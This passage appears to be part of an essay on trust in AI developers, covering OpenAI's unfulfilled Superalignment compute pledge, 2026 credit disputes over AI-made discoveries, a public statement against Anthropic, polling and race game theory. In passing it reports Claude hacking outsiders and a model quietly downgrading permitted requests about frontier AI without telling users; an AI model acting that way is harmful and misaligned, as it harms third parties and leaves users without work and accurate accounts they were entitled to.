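Nobody can judge a chief executive's character precisely enough to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%, though a colleague may be able to tell an honest executive from a dishonest one. If a company has kept *n* similar promises without a failure, then by a standard statistical rule its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. It would therefore take about 30 kept promises to support a figure of 90%, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. Keeping small promises is also weak evidence of what a company will do when a fortune is at stake.

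Checking works differently because it can reduce the loss. Suppose an inspector catches 80% of breaches before they do any harm. The expected loss from a breach falls from 9 to 1.8, and the threshold falls from 90% to 64% (1.8 ÷ 2.8), so a party that is 85% reliable becomes worth relying on. But if the loss is 999, the same inspector only lowers the threshold to 99.5%. An inspector would need to catch about 99% of breaches to lower it to 90%. When a breach could be catastrophic, the checks therefore need to be very good, and someone needs the power to act on them in time.

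The formula assumes that the person who decides also bears the loss. Suppose an investor gains 1 if a developer is careful, but if it isn't, the investor loses 1 and the public loses 8. The investor will fund any developer that seems more than 50% likely to be careful, but the threshold is about 90% when the public's loss is counted, and the public usually can't refuse the bet.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

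In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

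A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received the promised computing power. Quartz reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

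When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. This doesn't fit the original announcement well, because OpenAI had offered the computing power specifically for aligning superintelligence. If all safety work counts, filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT might count too.

The reported share of 1% to 2% could also be consistent with the pledge, depending on what it is a share of. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The pledge would then amount to 20 units, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over the four years. If the company's total use soon grew to 300 units a year, five units would be 1.7% of it. The four years also don't end until July 2027.

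The refused requests are harder to reconcile with the promise, and OpenAI can't give the rest of what it promised to a team that no longer exists. OpenAI probably broke the promise as the researchers who joined the team understood it. But the company published no amount, yearly schedule or record of use, so outsiders can't prove a breach, and OpenAI can't easily show that it kept the promise.

### Two disputes over private research

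On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reported that rumours about the proof's origin were already circulating among mathematicians. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) also reported that the company denied any ties to other research.

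Anthropic faced a similar suspicion that month, after it announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

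Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the company exaggerated what Claude did alone, which is a different fault from misusing a customer's secrets.

A matching result is weaker evidence of a leak than it may feel to the person whose work it matches. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that private material reached the company. If it did, a match is certain. If it didn't, there is still a 30% chance of a match, because both teams read the same papers and use similar tools. Seeing a match then raises the suspicion to:

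0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%

The company's denial hardly changes this, since an innocent company and a guilty one would both deny wrongdoing. A 27% suspicion is far from proof, but it is enough to change people's behaviour. If losing credit for a discovery would hurt a scientist nine times as much as a tool helps her, she needs to be 90% sure that the company did nothing wrong, and she is only 73% sure. She stops using the tool, and if the company is innocent, both are worse off.

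Better records could settle part of each dispute. An outside examiner could compare the date of a model's last training data with the dates of the conversations, and check the logs for whether any employee had opened those conversations. But no log would show whether a mathematician mentioned a promising method to a friend at OpenAI. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which does not use the outside force that OpenAI's solution relies on. The proof shows that they had done serious work, but it doesn't show where OpenAI got its method.

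### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It had more than 1,000 signers within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Lawrence Lessig, the law scholar who wrote about institutional corruption.

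The signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for three main reasons. They say that it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first"; that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support; and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

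Dario Amodei had answered much the same criticisms in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of them. In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic shows that a company can develop AI responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. He says this pressure is much stronger if Anthropic is at the frontier. He also lists safety measures that cost the company money or lost it political goodwill, such as supporting California's AI law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

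He also concedes that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law and a letter to Congress that gave misconfiguration as the best explanation for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retracted part of that letter.

The two sides mostly agree that Anthropic is racing. They disagree about whether having a careful company in the lead makes the race safer, which depends on whether competitors copy its precautions or only its speed. Competitors have done both. Other developers published safety policies after Anthropic did, but reviewers have since criticised the leading American developers for weakening their promises to pause.

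The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is accurate except for "quietly", since Anthropic published the new policy and an executive defended it in *TIME*. The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. The draft bill supports it, but Anthropic says it argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement, proposes a different standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he argues that anyone who does so must try as hard as possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, Amodei's proposals for binding rules count in his favour, but it would count against him if Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, as the organisers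 allege.

Anthropic's grades in the AI Safety Index suggest that it is safer than its competitors but still not safe. The number of signers adds little to the case against Anthropic, because they distrust it for different and sometimes opposite reasons. One signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, while others want to stop building it. Some also run AI businesses and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers. People who joined or funded Anthropic because it promised to pause have the strongest complaint, since they can say that it betrayed them in Baier's sense.

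### Surveys of trust

In Pew Research Center polling from 2024, published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The experts know much more about the companies and are nearly as doubtful, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the public's distrust.

The public relations firm Edelman asks people whether they trust AI companies to do what is right. In figures it released in March 2024, 53% of people across the countries surveyed said they did, down from 61% five years earlier. In the United States the figure had fallen from 50% to 35%.

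These surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the other events of 2026, and their questions concern companies in general. Someone might trust Google to keep email private but not trust it to delay a dangerous model. Polls about whether AI is developing too fast measure something different, because a person can trust a developer and still want stricter laws, or distrust it and want faster progress. None of these figures shows whether the distrust is deserved, which is what matters for O'Neill.

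### How distrust makes companies race

A company that would rather lead alone than pause with its competitors has a reason to race no matter how much it trusts them. But distrust can cause a race even between companies that would both prefer a joint pause. The first number in each cell is the value to company A, and the second is the value to company B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
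| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gains 1 by pausing too (3 instead of 2). If B continues, A loses 1 by pausing (0 instead of 1). So *G* and *L* are both 1, and A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. If falling behind were much worse, say −6 instead of 0, *L* would be 7 and the threshold would be 7/8, or 87.5%. Both companies could sincerely want a joint pause and still race, because neither is that sure the other will pause.

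Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026 when it called for a coordinated slowdown, warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead" (quoted in Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*). But a company that keeps going for this reason gives its competitors more grounds to distrust it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasts both companies' warnings with the launches and planned share sales that accompanied them. That contrast would hardly make a competitor more confident that either company would pause.

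Distrust has also led people to start competing companies. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. In a 2017 email that became evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Sutskever told Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. More competitors make it harder for one person to control the technology, but more companies must then trust one another before any of them will slow down.

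### Repairing trust

An apology is the quickest response to a broken promise, but it doesn't always restore the most trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a recorded interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating on purpose. A company accused of dishonesty may therefore do best by denying it, whether or not it is guilty.

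Deception can do lasting damage to trust. *Promises and Lies* (2006), by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, describes a repeated money game in which players who had behaved selfishly could win back trust by behaving well for several rounds. If they had also deceived their partners, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology. An experiment with small sums can't show how investors or governments would react, but it suggests that OpenAI's exit agreements may have harmed trust less than the doubts about what its leaders had known.

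Disclosure is more useful if people can check it. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a backlash because its model Fable 5 downgraded some requests about building frontier AI without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would keep downgrading these requests but would show users when an older model, Opus 4.8, was answering instead. Each user could then confirm the change. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report had no similar way to find out that the private version described the speed-up with less certainty than the public one.

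A company can also agree in advance to pay a penalty if it breaks a promise. Suppose being trusted is worth $1 billion to a developer, and it will forfeit $2 billion if an auditor finds a breach. A developer that intends to cheat will still make the promise if its chance of being caught is below 50%. An honest developer with a 2% chance of being wrongly found in breach expects to lose only $40 million. The auditor must therefore be accurate enough for the penalty to deter cheaters without deterring honest developers. No frontier developer is known to have accepted a penalty like this for breaking its safety policy.

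| Repair | Cost to a trustworthy company | Could an untrustworthy one imitate it cheaply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | Embarrassment and perhaps legal risk | Yes |
| Disclosure | Effort and some secrets | Yes, if it chooses what to publish and nobody can check |
| Penalty agreed in advance | Small, if auditors seldom make mistakes | Only if its breaches are hard to detect |
| Outside verification | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Only if it can choose a lenient checker, restrict access or hide the result |

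OpenAI could have made its 2023 pledge much harder to imitate by stating the amount in hours of chip use, setting a minimum for each year, and letting an outside evaluator read the records of which teams used the chips. Everyone would then have known by July 2024 whether OpenAI had provided the first year's share. METR had planned a similar check of Anthropic's computing power, but Anthropic dropped it.
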